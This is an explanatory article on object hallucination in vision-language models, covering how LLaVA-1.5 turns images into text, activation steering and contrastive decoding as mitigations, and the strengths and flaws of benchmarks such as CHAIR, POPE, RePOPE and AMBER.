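# Object hallucination in vision-language models and its reduction by activation steering

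## Object hallucination and the parts of a vision-language model

Object hallucination occurs when a system describing an image names an object that the image does not contain. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, illustrated it with a photograph of a woman on the phone. Neural Baby Talk, a competitive captioning system at the time, produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photograph shows no bench. A second system correctly wrote only that a woman was talking on a cell phone.

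Large vision-language models (LVLMs) have largely replaced the captioning systems of that period, which did little more than write one sentence. An LVLM is a language model that receives an image together with text and writes text, so it can caption a photograph, describe it at length or answer questions about it. Object hallucination persists in all of these tasks. If an image contains no bench, a model hallucinates by answering yes when a user asks whether there is one, just as it does by mentioning a bench unprompted. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, list robotics and medical imaging among the fields that hallucinated descriptions can harm.

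Rohrbach and colleagues treat omission as a separate error from hallucination, because a caption is a summary and nobody expects it to mention everything in view. Zhou and colleagues define object hallucination more broadly and include the omission of essential features, so two papers that both claim to reduce it may not mean exactly the same errors. The common measures also differ. CHAIR, a score for captions, counts only absent objects that a caption mentions, while POPE, a set of yes/no questions, also penalises a wrong "no".

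A description can also be wrong about an object that is present. *GLSim* (2025) gives the examples of a model calling a blue car red (an attribute error) and placing a cat on a table when it is underneath (a relation error). *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) labels hallucinations word by word in a dataset of about 155,000 annotated texts. For an object hallucination, it marks only the word for the absent object. For an attribute error, it marks the object and the property together, and for a relation error, both objects and the word that links them. Another class covers errors about the whole scene, such as "sunny" for the wrong weather.

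Miscounts are harder to classify. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats "two cars", for an image with one, as an attribute error, while *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) counts errors in the number of objects as object-level errors. Under the plain definition, a miscount is not object hallucination, since a car is present. Reporting a dog when the image has only a cat is object hallucination, although the fuzzing paper classifies this as an attribute error too. These distinctions matter when reading results, because a method can stop a model from mentioning absent objects without correcting attribute errors such as a wrong color.

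### From a photograph to a sentence

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an LVLM with an unusually simple design. It is old by the standards of the field, but researchers still study it. *Counting Circuits* (2026), for example, examines it alongside two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5 the photograph of the woman and asks for a description.

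The first part of LLaVA-1.5 to process an image is its vision encoder, CLIP, which its developers trained to match images with captions. The software scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 squares, each 14 pixels a side. This version of CLIP has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), and it turns each square into a vector of 1,024 numbers that also carries information from the rest of the image. The vectors don't explicitly list which objects are present or absent, so the later parts of the model have to work that out.

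A projector then converts these vectors into a form that the language model can take in. The first LLaVA used a single matrix, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes as

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v,$$

where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's vectors and $H_v$ the converted ones. Liu and colleagues replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and found that it worked better. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the sizes for one version: 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers enter the projector and 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers leave it, 5,120 being the length of the vectors that the language model uses for words. The converted vectors are the image tokens.

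A text token is a word or a piece of a word, and the language model stores a vector (an embedding) for each token in its vocabulary. Image tokens join the sequence in the same way as text tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-VL the patch vectors enter the context like the embedding of any other token. One network then processes the photograph and the request together.

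That network is a stack of transformer layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. At every layer each token has a current vector, its hidden state, which researchers also call an activation. A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes two updates and adds them:

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}.$$

The term $a^{(\ell)}$ comes from the attention heads, and $m^{(\ell)}$ comes from a small network that processes each token separately. An attention head assigns a weight to every token up to and including the current one, then combines their information in proportion to those weights. One head may put most of its weight on the previous word, while another may put it on a patch of the image. Because the small network never mixes tokens, information from the photograph can reach the words of the caption only through attention.

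After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state $h$ of the most recent token and computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. Leaving out a normalisation step, the score of token $w$ is the dot product $s_w = u_w \cdot h$, where $u_w$ is a fixed vector for that token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Zhou and colleagues write the probability of the $i$-th token as $p(z_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$, where $s_{<i}$ is the tokens already written and $x$ is the input. Under greedy decoding, the software takes the most probable token. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the caption for the same photograph may mention a bench on one run and not on the next. The chosen token is added to the sequence, and the process repeats until the text reaches a length limit or the end-of-sequence token is chosen, a special vocabulary entry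 that stops the text. If this is the first token chosen, the caption is empty.

The hallucinated bench enters at one of these steps. After "while sitting on a", the next token will almost certainly be a noun for something people sit on, and a model that had never received the photograph could rank the candidates. That expectation from text alone is the language prior. Rohrbach and colleagues made it visible by training two auxiliary models, one that predicted objects from the image only and one that predicted the next word from the preceding words only. For a picture that a captioning system described as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", the image model proposed bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The text model's first guess for the last word was "fork". There was no fork. Park and colleagues state the condition for question answering as an inequality,

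$$P(A_{\text{hal}} \mid Q) > P(A \mid Q),$$

meaning that the question $Q$ by itself makes the hallucinated answer more probable than the right one. A language prior is not a defect as such. Without it the model could not write a grammatical sentence, and most of its guesses about what goes with a plate of food are good ones.

### Adding a vector to a hidden state

Activation steering intervenes in the middle of this process. While the model generates text, extra code takes a hidden state $h$ at some layer and puts an altered one in its place:

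$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector, which has the same number of entries as the hidden state, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Steering does not change the model's weights, and setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original model. A common way to obtain $v$ is to run the model on many correct descriptions and on matching descriptions with hallucinated objects, record the hidden states, and subtract the average of the second set from the average of the first. This is meant to cancel out other variation between the texts, leaving a difference related to faithfulness to the image.

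The technique came from text-only language models. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) subtracted the hidden states for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the scaled difference at one layer, a method it called activation addition. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) shifted the outputs of selected attention heads along directions associated with true answers. This raised the Alpaca model's truthfulness on a question benchmark from 32.5% to 65.1%.

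What the addition does to the next word is easiest to work out at the very end of the stack. If the edit falls on the final hidden state, and one again ignores normalisation, the score of each word changes from $u_w \cdot h$ to

$$u_w \cdot h + \alpha\,(u_w \cdot v).$$

The second term does not depend on the photograph. It gives every word a fixed bonus or penalty, so any penalty on "bench" is the same even when a bench is in plain view. Turner and colleagues therefore compare steering vectors to "virtual bias terms". The effect of an edit at an earlier layer can vary from image to image, because the remaining layers combine the shift with everything else in the sequence. For instance, the shift may change which image patches the later heads weight most heavily. This effect cannot be calculated from $v$ alone and has to be measured.

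Qwen3-VL adds vectors to hidden states by design. It takes features from three depths of its vision encoder and adds them to the hidden states in the first three layers of its language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Qwen3-VL learned to use these additions during training, whereas a steering vector is added after training, to a network that hasn't learned to use it. If $\alpha$ is too large, steering pushes the hidden states into regions where the later layers no longer work properly, and the model either repeats itself endlessly or produces no text.

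The formula also doesn't specify which tokens to edit. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that a model normally stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and computes only the newest token at each step. Editing the last token of the request once is therefore a different intervention from editing each new token as it appears, even with the same $v$ and $\alpha$. The same $\alpha$ can also produce edits of different sizes in different papers, because Turner and colleagues multiply the raw difference between two prompts' activations, while Li and colleagues first scale their direction by how much the activations ordinarily vary along it.

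Many of these methods carry the label "sparse", and the literature uses the word in two senses. In one, the edit touches few places. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *REVIS*, call their method sparse because it edits a single layer, and then only at tokens where a risk score is high; Li and colleagues speak in the same sense of a sparse set of attention heads. In the other, the edit touches few features. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

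$$h \approx \sum_i c_i d_i,$$

with most of the coefficients $c_i$ equal to zero. Changing one coefficient by an amount $\alpha$ adds $\alpha d_i$ to the hidden state, which is the steering formula again with a dictionary direction as $v$. Neither kind of sparsity implies the other. An averaged vector added at one layer may mix hundreds of dictionary features, and an edit to a single feature can run at every token of a long description.

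### Rival methods and access to the model

Steering competes with two other approaches. The first is to retrain the model on preference data, that is, on answers ranked by how faithful they are to the image; Wu and colleagues object that this takes a large, high-quality dataset and expensive computation, though once it is done the model runs at its normal speed. The second, contrastive decoding, leaves the hidden states alone and works on the next-word probabilities. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) applied it to LVLMs by running the model on the real image and again on a distorted copy. Huang gives a general form for the score of a word $w$,

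$$\text{score}(w) = a \log p_{\text{real}}(w) - b \log p_{\text{weak}}(w),$$

in which $p_{\text{real}}$ is the probability with the real image, $p_{\text{weak}}$ the probability with the weakened one, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. Only words on a list of allowed candidates compete at each step. Take invented numbers for the question whether there is a bench. The model gives "yes" 0.55 with the clear photograph and 0.70 with a blurred one, so "no" has 0.45 and 0.30. With weights of 2 and 1, "yes" scores about −0.84 and "no" about −0.39, and the answer flips to "no", because blurring the image had made "yes" more likely. The restriction to allowed candidates keeps the subtraction from promoting an absurd word merely because its $p_{\text{weak}}$ is tiny. The price is a second forward pass for every token, and *ClearSight* (2025) measured almost double the generation time. Steering needs only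 an addition at each edited state, although finding a good layer and strength beforehand can take many trial runs.

Whether contrastive decoding is worth the extra computation is disputed. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) attributes the improvement in free-form text to the restriction on allowed words, which brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, and none of it to the contrast. (MLLM is another name for much the same class of model.) If that is right, beating contrastive decoding is weak evidence that a steering method works, and the comparison that matters is with the unsteered model under greedy decoding.

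The approaches also differ in how much access to the model they need. In Huang's classification, some interventions need only the text that a service returns, contrastive decoding needs the scores over the vocabulary, and steering needs hooks into the hidden states during generation. Commercial services do not normally offer such hooks, so published tests of steering use open-weight models such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, whose parameters anyone can download. A company could steer its own closed model, but outside researchers could not repeat the experiment.

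## How object hallucination is measured

To measure object hallucination, an evaluator needs a list of the objects in the image and a way to find out which objects the model reports. CHAIR uses the objects mentioned in the model's free-form caption, while POPE uses the model's answers to questions about one object at a time.

### CHAIR: counting absent objects in captions

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in the same 2018 paper as the bench example. It has two versions, and lower is better for both:

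$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with at least one absent object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

The images come from MSCOCO (or COCO), a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined the objects belonging to 80 classes, such as person, dog, bench and dining table. A script splits each caption into words, makes plurals singular and looks the words up in a list of synonyms for these classes. "Player" counts as person, and in an example from *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022), "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" all count as dog. Without this step, a model that wrote "dog" where the human caption had "puppy" would be counted as hallucinating. Compound words need their own rule so that "hot dog" is not counted as a dog.

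An object counts as present if COCO annotators outlined it or if a person named it in a caption for the same image. Each source misses some objects. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "table", and people writing captions leave out much of what they see. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone produced hallucination rates that were too high. Objects outside the 80 classes don't affect the score, so a model can invent a lamp without penalty.

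Suppose a model writes two captions. Caption A is "A dog catches a frisbee beside a bench", but the photograph has no bench. Caption B is "A cat sleeps on a sofa", which is correct. The captions mention five objects and one is absent, so CHAIR_I is 1/5. One of the two captions contains a hallucination, so CHAIR_S is 1/2. If caption A also mentioned a car that wasn't in the photograph, CHAIR_I would rise to 2/6. CHAIR_S would stay at 1/2 because, as *THRONE* (2024) notes, it records only whether a caption contains a hallucination, not how many.

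Deleting "beside a bench" lowers both scores to zero and improves the caption. The caption "A dog" would also score zero, but it is a worse description. If the first photograph also shows a person and a car, the original caption's recall, the share of the objects present that it mentions, is 2/4 with or without the bench, while the recall of "A dog" is only 1/4. CHAIR does not measure this loss. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) therefore pairs CHAIR_S with recall on the same captions, which makes it harder for a method to look good just by making the model say less.

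Small changes in the prompt can change CHAIR scores substantially. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested five models with two prompts, "generate a short caption" and "provide a brief description". The original LLaVA's CHAIR_S rose from 32.7% with the first prompt to 62.7% with the second, as its average caption length grew from 64 to 91. The ranking of the models also changed. LLaVA's CHAIR_I was slightly lower than MultiModal-GPT's with the first prompt (10.5% against 11.1%) but slightly higher with the second (18.8% against 18.2%).

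Researchers have since moved closer to a standard setup. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail" and lets the model write up to 512 tokens. Other papers also report results with a limit of 64 tokens, and the limit greatly affects the score. In *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 has a CHAIR_S of 31.5% at 64 tokens and 50.6% at 512, measured on 500 random COCO images, a common sample size. With a true rate near 50%, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, although comparing two methods on the same images reduces this noise.

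Despite its faults, CHAIR detects hallucinated objects that older caption scores miss. CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions, gave 0.87 to the sentence about the woman sitting on a nonexistent bench and only 0.54 to the correct sentence that left out the bench.

### POPE: asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid CHAIR's dependence on prompts and caption length. They wrote six questions for each of 500 COCO images, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three of the six are about objects in the image and three are about absent objects, so a model that always gives the same answer gets half of the questions right.

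How hard the "no" questions are depends on which absent objects they mention, and POPE comes in three versions:

- In the random version, a script draws the three objects at random from the classes that the image lacks.
- In the popular version, it takes the three most frequent classes in the dataset that the image lacks.
- In the adversarial version, it takes the three absent classes that most often appear together with the objects in the image. A desk with a laptop and a keyboard but no mouse is likely to get a question about a mouse.

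Each version has 3,000 questions. The 1,500 "yes" questions are the same in all three, so any difference between versions comes from the "no" questions. Many papers also use images from the A-OKVQA and GQA datasets, which brings the total to 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

There are four possible outcomes. Saying "yes" to a present object is a true positive (TP), and saying "no" to it is a false negative (FN). Saying "yes" to an absent object is a false positive (FP), and saying "no" to it is a true negative (TN). Only the false positives are object hallucinations. The usual scores are

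$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}, \quad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \quad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}, \quad \text{yes-rate} = \frac{TP+FP}{TP+TN+FP+FN}.$$

Here are three invented models, each answering 100 questions:

| Model | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
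| Leans towards "yes" | 45 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 80% | 75% | 90% | 81.8% | 60% |
| Leans towards "no" | 35 | 15 | 5 | 45 | 80% | 87.5% | 70% | 77.8% | 40% |
| Always says "yes" | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |

The model that leans towards "no" hallucinates a third as often as the one that leans towards "yes" and makes the same number of mistakes overall, but it gets a lower F1 because F1 ignores true negatives. This makes F1 an awkward main score for a hallucination benchmark, though Li and colleagues chose it for POPE. It also makes the yes-rate important, especially when a mitigation method may have shifted it.

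In 2023 MultiModal-GPT behaved like the model in the last row of the table, answering "yes" to every question in the popular version, for an F1 of 66.67%. LLaVA answered "yes" almost as often, which weakens one of the original arguments for POPE, that its scores depend less on wording than CHAIR's do. Li and colleagues found that LLaVA's F1 varied little across four wordings of the question (a standard deviation of 0.78 points, against 3.22 for CHAIR_I across four caption prompts). But a model that answers "yes" to almost everything will score about 66.7% however the question is worded, so the comparison does not show that POPE would be equally stable for a model that is better at telling present objects from absent ones.

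Li and colleagues tested whether yes/no answers predict what a model writes in a caption, using two models whose answers were more balanced. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions; MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 and mentioned five. The agreement is strong, but InstructBLIP's captions averaged about eight words in the same paper's CHAIR test, and short captions offer few chances to contradict an earlier answer. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports that yes/no results sometimes disagree with a model's detailed descriptions. A method tested only on POPE could therefore still leave hallucinations in long captions.

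### Errors in POPE's answer key

POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels, some of which are wrong. In *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024) found a plate labelled as a bowl and a computer monitor labelled as a TV. They corrected such errors and removed ambiguous cases, such as whether a table with a bag on it is a dining table.

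Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, did this more systematically. Two people looked at all 500 images again and agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for every question:

| Original label | Label confirmed | Label wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The wrong "yes" labels often involve a similar or related object, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. Most of the wrong "no" labels involve things that are hard to spot, such as people behind glass, chairs hidden behind a tennis player, or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Other cases are ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

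Neuhaus and Hein then corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored 17 open-weight models on both the original and revised versions. In the revised ranking by average F1, Ovis2-4B rose from third to first, InternVL2.5-78B from twelfth to second, and PaliGemma2-3B from fourteenth to fourth. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth, and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama from seventh to sixteenth.

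On the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B averaged about 217 false positives per version and InternVL2.5-78B averaged 64. The smaller model hallucinated more than three times as often but still ranked far higher by F1, because it said "yes" more readily, which raised its score on the original labels. It answered "yes" to 1,402 of the 1,500 objects that COCO lists as present, but only about 1,360 of those 1,500 labels are either correct or ambiguous. So at least 40 or so of the answers counted as correct were for objects that the re-annotators could not see.

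The top 17 F1 scores on the original benchmark span only 4.4 points, from 85.7% to 90.1%. With labels this noisy, a one-point gain on COCO POPE is hard to interpret, particularly if the yes-rate also changed. Precision and recall are more robust. Neuhaus and Hein found that the models' rankings on both stayed roughly the same after the label corrections.

### AMBER and MMHal-Bench

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that tests captions and yes/no answers on the same images. Its 1,004 photographs come from the image site Unsplash and the COCO test set, which has no public labels that a model could have trained on. Annotators listed every visible object, including background such as floors and carpets, and the lists cover 337 object classes, compared with COCO's 80. For each image, they also listed absent objects that a model would be likely to hallucinate.

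The caption prompt is simply "Describe this image." Let $R$ be the set of objects that a response mentions (leaving out nouns that are nowhere in AMBER's object lists), $A$ the objects that annotators saw, and $H$ the likely hallucinations. The scores for one response are

$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|}, \quad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|}, \quad \text{Cog} = \frac{|R \cap H|}{|R|},$$

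and Hal, which is 1 if CHAIR is above zero and 0 otherwise. Take caption A again, with the dog, the frisbee and the absent bench, and suppose that annotators listed a dog, a frisbee, a person and a car as present and a bench as a likely hallucination. CHAIR is 1/3, Cover is 2/4, Hal is 1 and Cog is 1/3. Cover does the job of recall, and it would fall if the model left out the frisbee.

AMBER's CHAIR differs from COCO's CHAIR_I. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that AMBER scores each response and then averages the scores, while the COCO version pools all mentions first. For captions A and B, averaging gives (1/3 + 0)/2 = 1/6, whereas pooling gave 1/5. AMBER and COCO also use different object lists and prompts.

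The formula for Hal depends only on objects, so a caption that calls a blue car red does not raise the score. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* describes Hal as including attribute and relation errors, but Wang and colleagues write that AMBER tests attributes and relations only through its yes/no questions.

The yes/no half of AMBER has 14,216 questions. The correct answer to every question about whether an object exists is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would get all of those right. Wang and colleagues compute precision and recall for "no" answers, whereas POPE computes them for "yes" answers, so high recall on AMBER means that the model reliably rejects false suggestions. They also compute accuracy over all questions to catch models that reject everything.

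They also cut responses off at different lengths and found that Cover and Hal rise together. Invented objects appeared mostly in the middle and later parts of a response. Longer descriptions therefore tend to cover more of the image but also contain more errors, so a low Hal score means little without the Cover score.

MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, uses open questions instead of captions or yes/no answers. It has 96 image-question pairs covering 12 object categories and eight types of task. In an example of an open question elsewhere in their paper, the original LLaVA is asked for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle. It answers that the rider is a woman, though nobody is on the motorcycle. Sun and colleagues made the benchmark hard by keeping questions that a version of LLaVA had trouble answering, so it may be somewhat harder for LLaVA than for unrelated models.

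GPT-4 grades the MMHal-Bench answers, which allows realistic questions but makes the score depend on the judge as well as on the model being tested. Sun and colleagues observe that automated judges may favour longer answers, which tend to contain more hallucinations. The benchmark is also so small that one answer changes the share of hallucinated responses by about a percentage point.

### Tests for lost ability

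A model can do better than another on a hallucination benchmark and worse on other tasks. Using A-OKVQA images, Li and colleagues found that MiniGPT-4 scored 72.5% on POPE and LLaVA 66.6%, but on ordinary questions about the images MiniGPT-4 scored 38.7% and LLaVA 50.5%. Papers on mitigation therefore often add a general benchmark to check that the intervention has not made the model worse at other tasks.

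MME is a commonly used benchmark with 14 subtasks on perception and reasoning, mostly with yes/no answers. *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) uses only four of them (existence, count, position and colour), and *Generate, but Verify* (2025) describes the same four as a hallucination subset called MME-Hall. Only the existence subtask tests object hallucination in the narrow sense. If a paper reports only MME-Hall, its results don't show whether the model has become worse at other tasks, such as reasoning about an image.

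MM-Vet has open-ended questions that combine several skills, such as reading the prices in a photograph and adding them up, and GPT-4 grades the answers. MMMU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from university subjects with up to ten options, which a script can mark. It excludes questions that language models could answer without the image. MMStar, which *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* uses as its ability test, applies a similar filter. This filter matters because a method that makes a model ignore the image might not lower its score on questions that can be answered without it.

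Of these tests, only MMHal-Bench and MM-Vet use a model as judge. Scripts with fixed rules can score the others, so scoring is cheap and repeatable, but the rules also produce errors. Wang and colleagues note that their software may count the colour "orange" as a fruit, or "water bottle" as a mention of water.

### Where models stand

Qin and colleagues, who published in May 2026, ran their experiments on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Without any intervention, these scored as follows (all in percent):

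| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S, 64 tokens | 31.5 | 20.8 |
| CHAIR_S, 512 tokens | 50.6 | 35.5 |
| AMBER CHAIR | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| AMBER Cover | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| AMBER Hal | 33.7 | 23.6 |
| AMBER Cog | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| POPE accuracy, GQA adversarial | 75.1 | 78.8 |

The AMBER figures for LLaVA-1.5 are close to those that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, but the paper's CHAIR_I values are harder to believe. The paper reports a CHAIR_I of 17.8% for Qwen2.5-VL at 64 tokens, although only 20.8% of the captions contain any hallucination. For both figures to be right, about six in seven of the objects mentioned in the faulty captions would have to be absent from the images, unless those captions mentioned far more objects than the rest.

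Qwen2.5-VL hallucinates less than LLaVA-1.5 on every measure here, but it also covers slightly less of the image. The AMBER paper reports a Hal of 30.7% and a Cover of 67.1% for GPT-4V, a closed model. GPT-4V's descriptions contained errors more often than Qwen2.5-VL's, but they also mentioned far more of what was in the image. GPT-4V dates from 2023 and the two open models are not recent either, so these figures don't show how the leading models of 2026, open or closed, would perform.

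Accuracy on the random version of POPE on COCO is close to its ceiling. If RePOPE's re-annotation is right, a model that answered every clear question correctly and happened to match the original label on every ambiguous one would reach about 95% accuracy. InternVL2.5-26B scores 94.7%, partly by agreeing with wrong labels.

Qwen2.5-VL hallucinates very few objects on this version, although its accuracy of 85.2% and F1 of 83.1% leave more room for improvement. Because the questions are split evenly between objects that are present and absent, these two scores determine the whole confusion matrix, which has about 411 missed objects and only 32 false positives in 3,000 questions. The method that Qin and colleagues propose, a form of contrastive decoding, raises accuracy to 91.1%, but the same calculation still gives about 32 false positives, so practically all of the gain comes from recognising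 objects that are present.

Models have more room to improve on the adversarial questions. By the same calculation, Qwen2.5-VL wrongly answers "yes" to about 304 of the 1,500 "no" questions on GQA images. Some of those may be labelling errors, since Li and colleagues used an automatic segmentation tool to label the GQA images when they extended POPE, and RePOPE covers only the COCO images. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding DASH-B, a benchmark that asks the same kind of question about absent objects that are harder to rule out. Models also have much room to improve on long captions. With a 512-token limit, more than a third of Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions mention something that is not in the image.

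## Causes in the training data and the language model

An LVLM learns to describe images by predicting the next token of existing captions. A correct prediction lowers the training loss whether or not the model used the image. If most training captions that mention a dining table also mention chairs, a model that has just written "table" can predict "chair" fairly well from the text alone. This shortcut fails only for tables without chairs, which are too rare in the training data to correct it much. Given a photograph of a table without chairs, the model may therefore mention chairs anyway.

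POPE's adversarial questions, which ask about objects that often appear with the visible ones, provide some evidence for this. *Causal-LLaVA* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that InstructBLIP scores 89.3% on the random version and 77.3% on the adversarial one, while LLaVA-1.5 drops only from 87.3% to 84.2%. Labelling errors could explain part of the gap, since an object that usually appears with the others is more likely to be present but unlabelled. The scores also don't show where a model learned the association. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) proposes that LVLMs learn it during training, but objects such as chairs and tables also appear together in the text used to train the language model before it received any images.

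### Co-occurrence, uncertainty and position

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues found three properties that distinguish hallucinated objects from real ones. They mostly studied descriptions by MiniGPT-4, so their measurements are of historical interest, but later papers still cite the properties.

For co-occurrence, they gave each description a score:

$$\text{CoScore} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{|S(o_i) \cap S(o_j)|}{|S(o_i)| + |S(o_j)|}.$$

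Here $i$ runs over the hallucinated objects in the description, $j$ over all the other objects in it, and $S(o)$ is the set of descriptions that mention object $o$. If 1,000 descriptions mention a table, 800 mention a chair and 600 mention both, a hallucinated chair in a description that also mentions a table adds 600/1,800, or 1/3, to the score. On 5,000 COCO images, descriptions with hallucinations tended to score higher than those without.

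This evidence is weaker than it seems. Under the formula as printed, a description with no hallucinated objects always scores zero, so descriptions with hallucinated objects would score higher whatever the model did. Even if the researchers summed over all objects in the clean descriptions, the score is a total, not an average, so descriptions that mention more objects would score higher. Those descriptions also have more chances to contain an error.

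The uncertainty of an object is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the object's word when writing it. In 200 images checked by hand, hallucinated objects mostly had high uncertainty. For example, MiniGPT-4 described people around a table and added a window that wasn't there, when "window" had a probability of 0.15 and "book" 0.17. If sampling less probable words caused most hallucinations, greedy decoding would remove most of them, because it always picks the most probable word. But it lowered CHAIR_S by six points or less in five of the six models that Zhou and colleagues tested (from 26.8% to 25.1% for MiniGPT-4), and by 16 points in mPLUG-Owl. For most of these models, uncertainty is therefore more useful for predicting hallucinations than for explaining them.

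Hallucinated objects cluster towards the end of a description, with position measured as the object's place in the description divided by the description's length. In the later part of the descriptions, between 23% and 44% of the objects were hallucinated, depending on the model. The overall CHAIR_I of the same six models was between 7.3% and 16.5%, but the comparison is rough because that score came from other images and automatic scoring. By the same rough comparison, high uncertainty did not indicate hallucination in LLaVA, where 10% of high-uncertainty objects were hallucinated, against 11.3% overall.

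Zhou and colleagues then used the three properties to build LURE, a second model that rewrites finished descriptions. They trained it on captions with two changes: they inserted objects likely to appear alongside those already mentioned, and they put placeholders in place of objects that were uncertain or mentioned late, so that LURE would learn to reconsider them. LURE lowered MiniGPT-4's CHAIR_S from 26.8% to 19.7%. Leaving out any one of the three properties raised it to between 21.2% and 22.6%. Because this experiment tested the corrector rather than the model that made the errors, it shows that the properties help to find hallucinations, but not that they cause them.

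The paper also claims to prove, for a toy classifier of two objects, that training on fewer co-occurring pairs reduces errors. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of the $N$ training samples that contain both objects, $d$ the number of dimensions and $A$ the combined strength of the two objects' signals. Leaving out a vanishing term, the error rate in the proof simplifies to

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{A}{\sqrt{A + 2d/(N\rho)}}\right),$$

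where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As $\rho$ rises, the square root shrinks, the fraction grows and the error falls. That is the opposite of what the theorem states, so the theory adds nothing to the case for co-occurrence.

### Entangled object representations

Hu and colleagues looked for the association inside the original LLaVA. At each stage of the network, they averaged the visual hidden states for each class of object and plotted the averages using principal component analysis, which reduces long vectors to a few dimensions while keeping as much of their spread as possible. After the vision encoder, the point for "dining table" was not especially close to those for the ten classes that most often appear with it. After the projector, all eleven points formed a tight cluster. The cluster persisted through about the first 25 of the language model's 40 layers, loosened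 around layer 30 and was visible again at the last layer. Cars and the objects that usually appear with them showed a similar pattern.

LLaVA's developers kept the vision encoder frozen and trained the projector, so the timing fits the idea that LLaVA's own training data produced the cluster. But the plots include no measure of closeness, and objects that appear together, such as a chair and a table, are often related in meaning too, so they might end up near each other for either reason.

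To test whether this entanglement causes hallucination, Hu and colleagues retrained the model with extra modules based on an idea from causal inference, the backdoor adjustment. Let $X$ be a table in the image, $Y$ the word "chair" and $z$ the type of scene. Ordinary training learns

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z \mid X),$$

and the adjustment replaces $P(z \mid X)$ with $P(z)$, so that a table no longer makes a dining room more likely. Suppose a model writes "chair" with probability 0.9 for tables in dining rooms and 0.1 for tables elsewhere. If dining rooms make up 80% of the images with tables but 30% of all images, the ordinary average is 0.74 and the adjusted one 0.34.

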